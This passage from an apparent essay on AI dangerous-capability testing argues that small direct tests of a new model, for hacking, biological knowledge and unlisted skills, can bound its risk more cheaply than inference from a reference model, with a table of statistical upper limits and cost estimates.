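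In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. Compute can still be a reasonable way to decide which companies need oversight, but it is a poor reason to exempt a particular model from testing.

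### Short tests that replace the inference

A surprisingly small direct test is as informative as the inference from a tied model. The table gives the 95% upper limit on a new model's success rate from its own results, with no assumption about general scores or residuals:

| Result of testing the new model itself | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 20 | 14% |
| 1 in 20 | 22% |
| 3 in 60 | 12% |
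| 5 in 100 | 10% |
| 25 in 500 | 7% |

If a model fails all 20 attempts in a direct test, the upper limit on its success rate is 14%. Inference from a reference model gives the same limit when the reference model's rate is known to be exactly 5% and s is 0.5. If s is 1, even a direct test with one success in 20 gives a much tighter limit than the inference. The direct test still depends on good elicitation and a representative sample of tasks, but so did the test of the reference model.

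The cheapest test of knowledge is a few hundred short questions that require a best guess, asked again with four answer options. At the prices Desai and colleagues paid for judging documents, 500 such questions would cost less than \$40. The questions have to be new and specific to the risk, and the testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer.

Testing hacking requires longer tasks, but testers can reuse existing simulated networks. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 20 runs would cost about \$8,600, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Each run takes nearly two days, however, so the total time is significant unless testers do the runs in parallel. Testers can start with short tasks that the reference model failed and move to the full network only if the new model solves some of them. They can also stop after a few successes, which are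 enough to show that the new model is not similarly safe.

Biological risks are the hardest to test cheaply, because the most realistic test involves people in a laboratory or a simulation. Short questions about the knowledge and troubleshooting the work requires, asked with and without the relevant documents, could serve as a first screen. If the new model did no better than the reference model on several hundred of them after light fine-tuning, the case for skipping the study with people would be fairly strong. If it did clearly better, the general score would not justify skipping the study.

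To check for skills that nobody has listed, a developer could ask its new model 20 questions on each of 40 varied skills, 800 in all, and compare the results with those of its previous model. Most of the large gaps would be due to chance, so the developer would retest the skills with the five or ten largest gaps, using several hundred new questions for each. Identifying who wrote an unpublished text could be one of the 40 skills.
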